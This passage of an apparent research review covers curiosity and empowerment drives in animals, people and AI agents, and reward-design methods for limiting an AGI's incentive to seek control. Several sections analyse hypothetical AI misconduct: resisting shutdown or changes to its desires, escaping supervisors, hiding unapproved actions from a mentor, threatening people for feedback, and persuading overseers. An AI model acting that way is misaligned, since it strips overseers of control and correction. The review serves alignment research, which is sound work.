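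Stronger evidence for a distinct curiosity mechanism comes from the zona incerta, a small region deep in the brain. *Seeking motivation and reward* describes a circuit that runs from the prefrontal cortex through the zona incerta to the periaqueductal gray in the brainstem. Animals seek more information when researchers switch this circuit on and less when they switch it off. Takaya Ogasawara, Ilya Monosov and colleagues reported in 2022 that temporarily inactivating the zona incerta made monkeys less inclined to seek new objects. This evidence is causal because the experiments changed brain activity and measured the effect on behavior.

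The zona incerta is involved in feeding and hunting as well as curiosity. According to *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting*, stimulating one type of neuron there can make animals binge on food, and the same type helps to drive hunting. Animals prefer the side of a cage where they receive this stimulation. The review suggests that the region may support motivated investigation in general, with hunting as one example. Hunting is also an attempt to control another animal, so a circuit for investigating things may also help animals to seize them.

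### Wanting a choice that changes nothing

*A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* reports that animals and people prefer situations in which they have a choice, even when choosing takes more effort and doesn't lead to a more valuable outcome.

In a 2011 experiment by Lauren Leotti and Mauricio Delgado, people saw a symbol that indicated whether they would choose between two keys themselves or have to accept the computer's choice. They won the same amount on average in both cases, but they liked the symbol for choosing themselves more, and it produced more activity in the striatum, a brain region involved in reward.

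*The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning* likewise found more activity in the putamen, part of the striatum, when people expected a choice than when they did not. The insula, the cerebellum and a region that helps plan movements were also more active. But people who expect to choose have to prepare a decision as well as look forward to making it, so the scans alone can't show that people find control rewarding.

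If two keys have the same odds of winning, the choice between them carries 0 bits of information about the winnings. People who still prefer to choose aren't seeking empowerment over their winnings. They may like the act of choosing, or they may suspect that one key is better and want the chance to find out which, in which case their preference would be partly curiosity.

Mimi Liljeholm and colleagues came closer to measuring a preference for empowerment itself. They study "instrumental divergence", which is how much the likely outcomes of one action differ from those of another. For two actions with outcome probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$, a standard measure of this difference is

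$$D = H\!\left(\frac{P_1 + P_2}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P_1) + H(P_2)}{2}$$

This divergence equals the mutual information between action and outcome when a person takes each action half the time. For example, suppose that in one room the left slot machine gives a red token 90% of the time and a blue one otherwise, and the right machine does the reverse, so the divergence is 0.53 bits. In another room, both machines give each color half the time, so the divergence is 0. A person who used both machines equally would get the same mixture of tokens in either room, and the same money if the colors were worth the same.

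Mistry and Liljeholm reported in 2016 that people preferred options with higher divergence when the expected payoff and the unpredictability of the outcomes were equal. In another experiment, they compared playing for oneself with letting a computer play, to rule out that people simply liked varied outcomes. They concluded that flexible control may be valuable in itself.

This is better evidence for a control drive than a preference for keys with identical payoffs, because people really could affect which outcome they got. It still doesn't show that the drive is innate. Adults have spent years learning that their wants change and that distinct options are useful when they do, so they may choose distinct options in the laboratory out of habit.

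### Making things that make more things

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) looked for an empowerment drive in 29,493 people playing *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to make new ones, up to a total of 720. Only about 1 in 75 combinations works. The game gives no outside reward, yet nine players found every element.

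Brändle and colleagues measured an element's empowerment by how many other elements it could help make. "Human", made from clay and life, leads to 83 elements, while "alien", made from space and life, leads to only one. Since players don't know the game's rules in advance, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate which combinations would work and what they would produce. They used the estimates to predict which combinations players would try, and compared empowerment with a simple form of curiosity that favors elements the player has rarely used.

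Empowerment predicted choices better than curiosity did, with weights of 0.38 and 0.22 respectively. Players were also more likely to use a new element immediately if it could lead to many others, and to keep playing after making such elements. Recent successes that didn't open up new possibilities had the opposite effect, perhaps because players liked to stop after a success.

Some of the empowerment effect could come from players trying combinations they expected to work. To check this, Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failed choices only with other failures. Empowerment still predicted players' choices, but with a weight of only 0.08. This analysis used the game's real rules instead of the networks' estimates, so the weights aren't strictly comparable. Still, the remaining effect looks modest.

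Two smaller experiments tested whether players needed to understand the elements. In one, 97 people played a version with familiar names and pictures, and empowerment again predicted their choices. In the other, 98 people played with the same hidden rules but with scrambled pictures and nonsense names such as "Flut" and "Nank". The researchers found no evidence that these players sought empowerment, though the players still tended to try elements they had used less.

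This fits Byrnes's claim that people need knowledge to see what is empowering, and infants have very little of it. But it doesn't refute Cannell, who says the brain estimates empowerment from whatever it currently knows. In the scrambled game, players had almost nothing to base an estimate on.

A more serious problem is that the game doesn't separate control from curiosity. Making "human" gives a player more options, but it also leads to more new elements. A curious player who thought several steps ahead would want "human" for that reason alone. The study's curiosity model only counts how often a player has used each element, so it can't represent this kind of planning. A better test would offer some elements with many familiar uses and others with a few unknown uses.

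### Language models in the same game

Language models are another reason for caution. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had four models from 2024 play *Little Alchemy 2* for 500 turns. They prompted each model with the rules, its inventory and its earlier attempts.

| Player | Elements found in 500 turns |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9 |
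| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Humans | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

Most of the models chose elements they had used less often and gave almost no weight to empowerment. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, gave empowerment more weight than people did. By the test Brändle and colleagues applied to humans, o1 would have a stronger empowerment drive than the human players.

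A simpler explanation is that o1 was trying to discover elements and worked out that some would help it more than others. It may also have learned solutions to this popular game from its training text. The test detects choices that increase future options, but it can't show whether the player values those options for their own sake or as a means to something else. The same doubt applies to the human results.

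Pan and colleagues also used a tool that separates the larger Llama model's internal activity into individual features. The feature most closely related to how little an element had been used was in layer 2, and the one most closely related to empowerment was in layer 72. The features that best predicted the model's choices were in layer 1, which suggests that the model might choose before processing empowerment.

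When the researchers turned off the empowerment feature, the model relied on empowerment even less, but turning off the other feature made most of its moves invalid. The two features are therefore distinct. But because the model couldn't play with the second feature off, the experiment doesn't show that each strategy can work without the other.

### People and agents in a survival game

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared adults, children and artificial agents in Crafter, a survival game that later researchers used to train empowerment-driven agents. People played for up to 20 minutes with no visible score and no instructions about what to achieve. Lidayan, Du and colleagues then used each player's record to calculate the variety of states visited, information gain and empowerment.

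People who unlocked more achievements had visited more varied states and had more empowerment. Information gain wasn't consistently related to achievement. Adults did better than children on most measures of exploration but had about the same information gain. The variety of states visited rose quickly and then leveled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that novelty may guide exploration early on and control may guide it later. Cannell had proposed a similar order, in which intelligent agents seek surprise first and control afterward.

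The way the researchers measured these quantities could produce much of this pattern. They added up one-step empowerment across all states, so a player who had 0.5 bits in each of 100 states would score twice as high as one who had 0.5 bits in each of 50, although neither had more control at any given moment. Achievements such as making a new tool also create new states, so successful players would tend to score higher whatever their motives.

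The late rise in empowerment has a similar explanation. The researchers estimated empowerment from each player's experience so far, and treated untried actions as having unpredictable results. A player has to repeat actions before the estimate can show control, so it would tend to rise after variety does.

Information gain had the opposite disadvantage, because the researchers averaged it over every move. Their formula uses only the number of times a player has tried an action in a state. The first attempt adds $\log_2 2$, or 1 bit, and the tenth adds $\log_2(11/10)$, or 0.14 bits. A player who tried many useless actions once each would score higher than one who repeatedly gathered wood to build a tool. The poor result for information gain is therefore weak evidence that people aren't curious.

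Children who talked to themselves more also had more empowerment, and children whose private speech contained more goals, such as "I need meat!", tended to explore better. These children may have been pursuing particular goals and gained control as a by-product. Lidayan and colleagues didn't train any agent on empowerment, so they couldn't test whether rewarding it makes an agent play more like a person.

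### Twenty rewards in a simulated fly

In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained artificial agents on 20 intrinsic rewards and compared the results with real animals. Each agent controlled a detailed simulation of a fruit fly's body. Ten times a second, it chose one of seven movements, such as walking forward, turning or grooming.

The comparison came from an earlier experiment in which nine flies walked on a floating ball in the dark with their heads held still. Activity in one brain region predicted whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later. The researchers simulated the experiment with their agents and tried to predict turns from the agents' internal activity and, separately, from their recent movement. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

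| Fly or reward | Left turns | Right turns | Accuracy from internal activity | Accuracy from movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 1,362 | 2,424 | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| Skill discovery ("Diversity Is All You Need") | 894 | 785 | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Novelty ("Never Give Up") | 76 | 121 | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| Empowerment of the current state | 63 | 4,850 | 50.0% | 50.8% |
| Influence of the action taken | 10,212 | 4 | 50.0% | 34.1% |
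| Increase in empowerment | 0 | 134,808 | no score | no score |
| Process empowerment | 0 | 0 | no score | no score |

The skill-discovery method, which rewards an agent for learning recognizably different behaviors, matched the flies best overall. Its agents also differed from one another about as much as the flies did. One fly turned left 140 times and right twice, while another turned right 543 times and left 27 times. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may follow a fairly fixed strategy, so that the population explores widely.

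The results favor one particular skill-discovery algorithm over the others and don't show that control explains the flies' behavior better than curiosity does. Skill discovery is closely related to empowerment, but none of the four plain empowerment rewards matched the flies, and neither did five other skill-discovery methods. A novelty reward came second.

The successful method also had an advantage, because it gives the agent a label for each skill and the researchers used a different label in each of the nine test runs. Some of the differences between runs therefore came from the design. Another method with the same arrangement produced much less variety, so the labels weren't the only cause. The agent's body readings alone predicted its turns 79.1% of the time, so its internal activity added little. The researchers trained each method only once, which makes it hard to tell a poor reward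 from an unlucky run.

Even a perfect match would not show that a fly's brain computes the reward used to train the agent, since evolution could have built a fly's turning habits directly.

### How far the two drives are separable

To show that curiosity and control are separate drives, researchers would need to change each without changing the other. For example, they could switch off the zona incerta circuit and test whether an animal still prefers to have a choice. They would also need a manipulation that removes the preference for choice but leaves the animal eager for information it can't use. The zona incerta experiments show that changing a circuit can change information-seeking, but they don't show that the desire for control stays the same.

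The evidence for a drive to know is better than the evidence for a general drive to control. Monkeys seek information about rewards they can't affect, and researchers can strengthen or weaken the search for novelty by intervening in the brain. People do prefer to have a choice, but this could come from curiosity about the options, experience of choice being useful, or an innate liking for control. The studies of *Little Alchemy 2*, Crafter and flies compare behavior with formulas. None of them manipulates a drive in the brain, so their evidence about human and animal motives is correlational. Scrambling the names and pictures in the alchemy game did change behavior, but it did so by changing players' knowledge rather than their motives.

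The dopamine system's role in both preferences also doesn't show whether they come from one drive or two. Dopamine neurons respond to both food and water, even though hunger and thirst are different drives.

Curiosity and a general control drive are probably separable, but nobody has demonstrated this in brains. Byrnes's account of innate drives fits the evidence somewhat better than Cannell's, mainly because animals do some useful things before they could have learned why they are useful. If Byrnes is right, there may be no single control drive for engineers to leave out of a brain-like AGI. They would have to consider status, anger and other specific drives one at a time, and the AGI could still learn to want control the way people learn to want money.

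## Training methods that keep curiosity without a lasting reward for control

Engineers choose what goes into a machine's reward function and how long each part lasts, so they can design one without first knowing how the brain separates curiosity from control. Byrnes argues for a research field devoted to such choices in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). The field would include curiosity drives and reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide training. Several existing methods could let a machine learn through curiosity without permanently rewarding it for control, though each removes only some of the machine's reasons for seeking control.

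### Switching curiosity off

The simplest method is to reward curiosity early in training and then stop. Engineers can set the curiosity reward's weight, $\beta$, to zero after a certain number of steps or lower it gradually.

Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would probably stay capable after such a switch. At the start of training, the machine knows nothing about the world or itself, so it can't work out that exploring is useful and needs a built-in reward to make it explore. Later, when it is trying to invent a better solar cell, for example, it will have learned that looking for surprises and new information helps, so it will keep looking without a curiosity drive.

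The same reasoning limits how much switching off curiosity can improve safety. A machine that can work out that information helps it design solar cells can also work out that money, computers and freedom from interruption would help. Curiosity gives it an open-ended reason to seek these things, because there is always more to learn. Without curiosity, the machine might still seek them, but only as far as they helped it design the solar cell.

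Curiosity also needs some direction while it is active. Byrnes worries that a machine with no other drive might spend forever internally simulating Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells that can produce endlessly complicated patterns. A perfect reasoner would learn nothing from these patterns, since they all follow from the rule, but a real machine could keep finding regularities it hadn't noticed.

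For this reason, Byrnes also suggests an early drive to pay attention to people and their language. The human brainstem seems to similarly direct newborns' attention to faces and speech. For speech, engineers would need only a program that recognizes human voices, which they already know how to build. They might be able to switch this drive off later too.

### Values that outlast the reward

A machine doesn't immediately lose the desires it learned from a reward when that reward stops. Byrnes explains this in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) by describing a brain-like AGI with two learning processes, one for facts and one for desires. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes a person's beliefs, while trying a new activity and enjoying it creates a desire to do it again. The AGI would plan using its learned desires, which are stored in a value function,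 and the reward function would only correct them afterward.

Suppose curiosity has taught a machine to value entering unfamiliar computer systems at 10 points. Once training stops rewarding curiosity, each entry earns nothing and moves this value a tenth of the way to zero. The value is still about 3.5 after 10 entries and takes 44 entries to fall below 0.1. If the machine has no chance to enter such systems during the rest of training, the value may still be 10 when the machine is released.

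An AGI might also avoid experiences that would change what it wants, just as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he won't become addicted. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he adds that people sometimes alter their own rewards, as when an alcoholic takes a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. Software could do this more easily than a person, for instance by changing its own learning rate.

Byrnes expects an AGI with desires about the distant future to resist changes to those desires by default. His example is a man leading a long disarmament project, who would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. But Byrnes doesn't think this resistance is inevitable, because people often welcome changes in their desires as they grow older.

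If an AGI locked in its early desires, engineers would struggle to predict which ones. That could depend on the order in which the AGI acquired them, and perhaps even on the random seed used in training. Reading the reward function would not be enough, because the AGI's desires would no longer match it.

Engineers might also want to stop an AGI's desires from changing because training brings them closer to the reward function, including its mistakes. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, a capable AGI could get good feedback by threatening people. Freezing its desires early might prevent this, but freezing them as soon as the curiosity reward is switched off would preserve the desires that switching it off was meant to remove. It would be safer to stop the curiosity reward, train the AGI in situations where its old curiosity would show, and freeze its desires only after that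 curiosity had faded.

Even then, the freeze has a drawback. Byrnes describes the dilemma in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). An AGI whose desires keep updating may eventually exploit flaws in its reward. If its desires stop updating, the concepts behind them may change meaning as the AGI learns and the world changes.

In the same post, Byrnes gives a reason to keep something close to curiosity permanently. He suspects that an AGI that enjoys understanding and dislikes confusion can come to take pride in being honest and clear with others, if it also has social drives that make it care what people think. He bases this partly on his own temperament. His 2025 post had said that a curiosity drive makes misalignment worse. The two views are compatible if curiosity is dangerous alone but useful with the right social drives, though nobody has tested that combination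 in an AGI.

### Rewards that run out

With a reward for information gain, engineers don't have to choose when to switch curiosity off. The reward shrinks as the machine learns. It also has a limit that an empowerment reward lacks. If $\theta$ stands for all the facts that count, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \beta\, r^i_t\right] \le \beta\, H(\theta)$$

The left side is the total curiosity reward the machine can expect, and the right side is its initial uncertainty multiplied by the reward's weight. Suppose a warehouse robot can learn 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts and earns 0.01 points per bit. It can expect at most 10 points from curiosity over its whole life. If disabling a camera always incurs an 11-point penalty, that penalty outweighs any curiosity reward the robot could expect from doing so. This penalty is sufficient for any discount factor, whereas the penalty needed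 to offset an empowerment bonus grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

In a very large world, this limit offers little protection. A machine that learned one fact per second would need about 32,000 years to learn a trillion. If each fact were one bit and earned 0.01 points, the limit on its total reward would be 10 billion points, too high for any ordinary penalty to match. Caron and colleagues proved that such bonuses fade, but their proof doesn't help if the agent never becomes certain enough about its environment.

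A changing world causes the same problem on a smaller scale. If ten facts about the warehouse change every day, the robot can earn up to ten bits a day for as long as it runs. People are an especially lasting source of new facts because they keep doing new things.

Engineers can narrow an agent's curiosity by rewarding it for learning only certain facts. They could reward a warehouse robot for learning the building's layout and how to handle the goods, but not for learning the guards' schedule. This suits a machine with a narrow job much better than a young AGI, which is given curiosity so that it will learn about almost everything.

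The robot could also earn another 10 points by erasing its records and learning the same 1,000 facts again. Engineers could prevent this by rewarding it only when its uncertainty falls below its lowest previous level.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Some extra rewards guide an agent without changing what is best for it to do. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied bonuses of the form

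$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state the agent leaves, $s'$ is the state it enters, and $\Phi$ is the potential, a number the designer assigns to each state to rate how promising it looks. The agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves back.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a robot walks in a loop from a hall (potential 0) to a corridor (potential 4), then to a laboratory (potential 10) and back to the hall.

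| Move | Bonus | Discount | Discounted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to corridor | 0.9 × 4 − 0 = 3.6 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Corridor to laboratory | 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Laboratory to hall | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0.81 | −8.1 |
| Whole loop | | | 0 |

If the designer had simply given the robot 4 points for entering the corridor and 10 for entering the laboratory, the first loop would have earned it 13 discounted points, and it could have walked in circles forever. Similarly, in 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle toward a goal, and it rode in loops, repeatedly collecting its shaping reward.

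Potential-based bonuses prevent this because each potential the agent gains on arrival is taken away when it leaves. Over $N$ steps, everything in between cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

As $N$ grows, the first term on the right approaches zero. The other term depends only on where the agent started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. The robot can't gain by settling in the laboratory, because it loses 1 point for each step it stays there, and in the long run these losses exactly cancel what it earned on the way.

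Ng and colleagues prove that adding a potential-based bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever the potential. They also prove that any other added reward, unless it only rescales the original reward, can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

Engineers could therefore even use empowerment as the potential without giving the agent a lasting reward for keeping its options open. However, the theorem only guarantees that the best policy for the original task stays the same. If a supervisor slows the task down, that policy may still be to get rid of the supervisor.

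Many curiosity rewards are not potentials, so engineers have to convert them. One approach gives the bonuses as usual and cancels them at the end of the episode, but the correction can be very large. If an agent receives a 10-point bonus at the start of a 1,000-step episode, with a discount factor of 0.99, the program has to subtract about 230,000 points at the end. Corrections of this size may help explain why Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found earlier policy-preserving methods effectively unsuitable for complex environments with long episodes. They propose a new conversion method to address this.

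### Potentials that depend on learning

A potential that depends only on where the agent is can't represent curiosity very well, because the same room is interesting on the first visit and dull on the hundredth. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, let the potential depend on $h_t$, the agent's whole history up to step $t$:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

The potential $\phi$ can now measure what the agent has learned as well as where it is. Lidayan and colleagues object to canceling such bonuses at the end of each episode, because information doesn't lose its value when the episode ends.

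They proved that in meta-learning, where one program trains another to be a good learner, adding a reward of this form doesn't change which learning strategy is best. They tested this with two slot machines, one paying out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and a learner with ten plays. A direct reward for playing whichever machine paid out first taught the learner to stick with that machine, even when it was the bad one. When they used the number of such plays as a potential instead, the learner improved faster and still reached the best strategy.

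A weaker guarantee provably holds for ordinary reinforcement learning. If the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training, then from some point in training onward, any policy that is best for the combined reward is also nearly best for the task. Because of the upper limit, the potential can't keep rising by a noticeable amount forever, so eventually the bonus can't be much larger for one policy than for another.

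In one test, only one of 100 levers gave a reward. When the potential was the number of different levers tried so far, the agent tried more levers and then settled on the right one. A bonus for varying its recent choices made it switch back and forth between the right lever and useless ones.

In *Mountain Car*, a driving task in which the car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, Lidayan and colleagues compared three rewards based on distance from the bottom:

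- A direct reward for distance taught the car to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting points.
- Distance as an ordinary potential preserved the best policy but didn't help the car learn, possibly because it lost points each time it rolled back.
- The greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over time, helped the car reach the goal sooner without teaching it to avoid the goal.

The same idea can fix the noisy TV problem. Engineers could base the potential on the best accuracy the agent's model has reached on a fixed set of examples. That accuracy can't keep rising while the agent watches static.

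An engineer could also use the highest empowerment the agent has ever reached as a potential. The agent would then earn a bonus for discovering how to get more options, but no continuing bonus for keeping them. This would remove much of its reason to guard its options. It would still have a reason to exceed its previous maximum, so escaping its supervisor for the first time could earn it a bonus.

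All these guarantees concern the policies that maximize reward, which real training may never find. Shaping can preserve the best policy and still affect the one that training produces. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, a learner given potential-based shaping bonuses makes the same updates throughout training as one without them that starts with different estimates of how good its actions are.

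An agent corrects its starting estimates only where it has enough experience. If the engineer uses empowerment as the potential and the agent rarely visits unsupervised places during training, it may still overvalue those places when training ends, although the best policy would ignore their extra options. Similarly, the guarantee for potentials based on learning takes effect only after some unknown point in training, and an agent could do permanent damage before then.

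### Leaving out empowerment, or limiting it

A more direct approach is never to reward control. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that AI would not want to dominate people unless someone built that desire in. They reasoned that the drive for dominance evolved in social animals and is separate from intelligence, so an intelligent machine could lack it.

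Stuart Russell, a co-author of both shaping theorems, replied that control is useful for almost any task. A robot rewarded only for fetching coffee can't fetch it after someone switches the robot off. If someone might switch the robot off and the robot can easily prevent that, the best policy for fetching coffee includes preventing it.

Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't require a drive for dominance. But Russell's coffee robot has no such drive, and it still has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't deliver the coffee if it is off. Leaving out an empowerment reward therefore doesn't remove the instrumental reasons to seek control. It is still worth doing because it removes a lasting reward for control. Once the coffee robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to prevent shutdown unless it expects more orders, whereas a robot rewarded for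 empowerment always has a reason to prevent it.

Designers who leave out empowerment still have to check their other rewards for incentives to seek control. Skill discovery rewards an agent for having distinct effects on the world, and a reward for choosing goals can make an agent protect its ability to choose. Leaving out empowerment may also make the agent less capable, since empowerment-driven agents in Crafter learned more than agents with earlier exploration rewards.

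A designer who wants to keep empowerment for its benefits can make it less dangerous by shortening its horizon, but two different horizons matter. One is the number of steps over which the program calculates empowerment. The other, set by the discount factor, is how far into the future the agent takes reward into account. An agent with four distinguishable actions has 2 bits of one-step empowerment, even if one of the actions shuts it down. If it collects those 2 bits at every step, staying on is worth a total of 200 bits with a discount factor of 0.99, but only 4 bits with a discount factor of 0.5.

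The engineer therefore has to shorten both. A low discount factor would make the agent bad at long tasks if it also applied to the task reward, so the program would need to discount the two rewards separately. Even then, an agent with a short horizon could gain a lot of control through small steps that each brought a quick reward.

Another option is to measure empowerment only over the objects the task requires. Suppose a robot arm controls three dials, each with four settings. It can produce 64 combinations, which gives it 6 bits of empowerment. Unlocking the laboratory door or copying itself onto another computer would add no empowerment unless these actions helped it keep control of the dials.

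Limiting empowerment to task objects removes the reward for gaining other kinds of control, but the arm still has a reason to defend the control it has. If a supervisor stopped the arm at random a quarter of the time, and the arm could see when this happened, its empowerment would fall to 4.5 bits.

An engineer might remove that reason too by calculating the arm's empowerment as if the supervisor never intervened and crediting the same reward during a pause. The arm would then lose no empowerment reward when the supervisor stopped it. But the program would have to distinguish the supervisor's interventions from ordinary faults, and the arm's task reward could still give it a reason to keep working.

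### Curiosity about questions

Engineers could also let a machine be curious without letting it act on its curiosity. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would produce theories that explain the available data. Another would answer questions by combining the theories' predictions, giving more weight to the more probable ones. People could use it for research or to block dangerous actions by other AIs.

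For example, suppose another AI is about to run a program on a hospital's network, and the rule is to block anything with more than a 2% chance of causing harm. The chance of harm is 1% under a theory with 90% of the weight and 40% under a theory with the remaining 10%. A system that used only the theory with the most weight would allow the program. Scientist AI would take the weighted average of the two, which is 4.9%, and block it.

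Such a system could use curiosity to choose which questions to ask. It could rank possible experiments by expected information gain, and people could decide which ones to run. Training would then give it no reason to seek control, as long as its reward never depended on what people did with its answers.

This condition is easy to break. If the system were rewarded for the information that experiments produced, it would benefit from choosing words that persuaded people to run them, and so could act on the world through what it said. A safer design would reward the system for accurate predictions and calculate the value of each experiment, but give no reward when people agreed to run it.

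People could also turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next step toward a goal and having another program carry out each answer. The system would also learn more slowly than one that could run its own experiments, since some questions about cause and effect require them, and developers in a hurry might not accept that delay.

Byrnes's favorite plan in his 2026 post also limits a curious machine mostly to thinking and talking. The AGI would have read-only access to books and websites, try to work out how the world could protect itself from dangerous superintelligence, and discuss its ideas with people. Unlike Scientist AI, it would have human-like social drives and a strong desire to find and share the truth.

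Byrnes says of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he considers the alternatives he knows even worse. People might ignore the AGI's good advice, or it might tell them what they wanted to hear. It might escape to act on its own conclusions if it cared too much about the future, or fail to concentrate on what mattered if it cared too little. Read-only access also wouldn't stop it from persuading people. Byrnes notes that superhuman persuasion could help get good advice accepted but could also do harm.

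### Exploring with permission

A machine that has to act in the world could ask a person before it explores. In one version of this idea, the agent Mentee tends to hand control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot. In a simpler version, the machine keeps control but waits for approval before each unusual action. For example, a robot that takes 10,000 actions a day might ask about the 50 from which it expects to learn most.

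This gives people a chance to stop the robot when it reaches the limits of what it knows, where it is most likely to make a mistake. The method depends on the mentor recognizing danger and the robot describing its plans accurately.

The robot's expected information gain is also a poor guide to risks it already understands. If it has often watched people switch off a security camera, it knows what will happen when it does the same, so it expects to learn nothing and doesn't ask for approval. As it learns more about the world, it will ask less often, even though it may become more capable of causing harm. Designers would need a separate list of actions that always require approval, such as disabling monitors or gaining access to new systems.

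Training the robot to respect that list brings back the problem Byrnes describes in *Reward Function Design*, that a reward function based only on visible behavior can't separate a penalty for breaking a rule from a penalty for being caught. If the mentor punishes every unapproved action they discover, the robot may learn to hide such actions instead of asking. A lock that opens only with the mentor's approval doesn't depend on the robot learning to ask, but it protects only what is behind it, and only if the robot can't open it some other way.

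## Rewarding an AI for human options instead of its own

An agent rewarded for its own empowerment has a reason to escape its overseers. Some researchers therefore propose rewarding an AI for people's empowerment instead, measured in the same way, as the most information that people's actions could carry into the future. An AI with this reward would gain from leaving people able to do many things, and its designers wouldn't have to work out what each person wants.

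### Early helpers

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. Since a robot has no reliable grasp of words like "harm", they proposed three quantities that it could calculate:

- The robot's own empowerment gives it a reason to preserve itself.
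- The person's empowerment gives it a reason to protect the person, because an injured person can do less.
- The person's influence over the robot gives it a reason to respond to what the person does.

Salge and Polani don't present this as a complete account of ethical behavior. The influence measure rewards responsiveness rather than obedience, so a robot that turned left whenever someone told it to turn right would score just as well as an obedient one. If an engineer simply added the three quantities together, self-preservation could sometimes outweigh protecting the person.

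In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) added the person's empowerment, rather than the robot's own, to the robot's ordinary reward. In one test, four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person on a grid. The helper could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. Du and colleagues compared this helper with others that tried to infer the person's goal.

| Helper | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
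|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Treats every cell as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Goal inference failed when the helper put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no further clues. The empowerment helper avoided this failure but was slower, because it cleared the way to places the person didn't want to visit. In a second test, real people steered a simulated moon lander with a helper. This helper used how widely the lander's final positions varied as a rough substitute for empowerment. It learned to steady the craft, and people landed successfully more often.

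Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, rewarded helpers for the number or variety of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. In one small world, a door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. A helper that looked far enough ahead stood on the switch so the leader could walk through, and the leader got an apple.

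In another world, the apple, which was the only thing the leader wanted, lay at the end of a corridor that the leader could enter without help. Helpers with a long horizon kept out of the way, but some with a short horizon blocked the entrance because the leader would have had fewer choices inside the corridor.

### Larger games and language models

These early methods worked in small worlds or relied on rough substitutes. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that could learn from images. It scores later states with and without knowledge of the person's latest action, and the helper's reward is the difference between the two scores. Song and colleagues later used similar scoring for language-model agents.

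They tested the method in *Overcooked*, a cooking game, by pairing the helper with a program trained to imitate human players. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points, compared with 69 when the helper acted at random and 5 when it used Du and colleagues' method.

This reward measures effective empowerment, the influence of the person's actual behavior. An exit the person never uses adds nothing to it, so the helper could lock that exit without losing reward, even though doing so would reduce empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it.

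Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment, $\mathcal{E}$, and the average reward $\mathcal{J}$ that the person earns:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how rationally the person acts and $e$ is about 2.718. Raising empowerment therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for $\mathcal{J}$, though quadrupling empowerment only doubles that minimum. The proof assumes a very long horizon, a world in which the person can reach every state, and possible goals spread evenly over those states. The guarantee covers an average over goals, so a person with one particular goal could still end up worse off.

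Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, adapted the idea to language models that help people write code. Their assistant is meant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. To create training examples, they cut an existing program at a random point and kept the longest continuation to which a language model assigned a high enough probability.

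Suppose the threshold is a probability of 50% and the model gives each successive word a probability of 90%. Six words together have a probability of 53% and seven have 48%, so the example stops after six. If the next word has a probability of only 20%, the assistant should leave it to the programmer.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. This is good evidence that stopping at decisions makes a coding assistant more useful. We can infer little from it about how a powerful agent would behave with a reward for human empowerment, because this assistant only learned to imitate text of a suitable length and was never rewarded for changing the programmer's situation.

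### Cannell's altruistic AGI and Byrnes's objection

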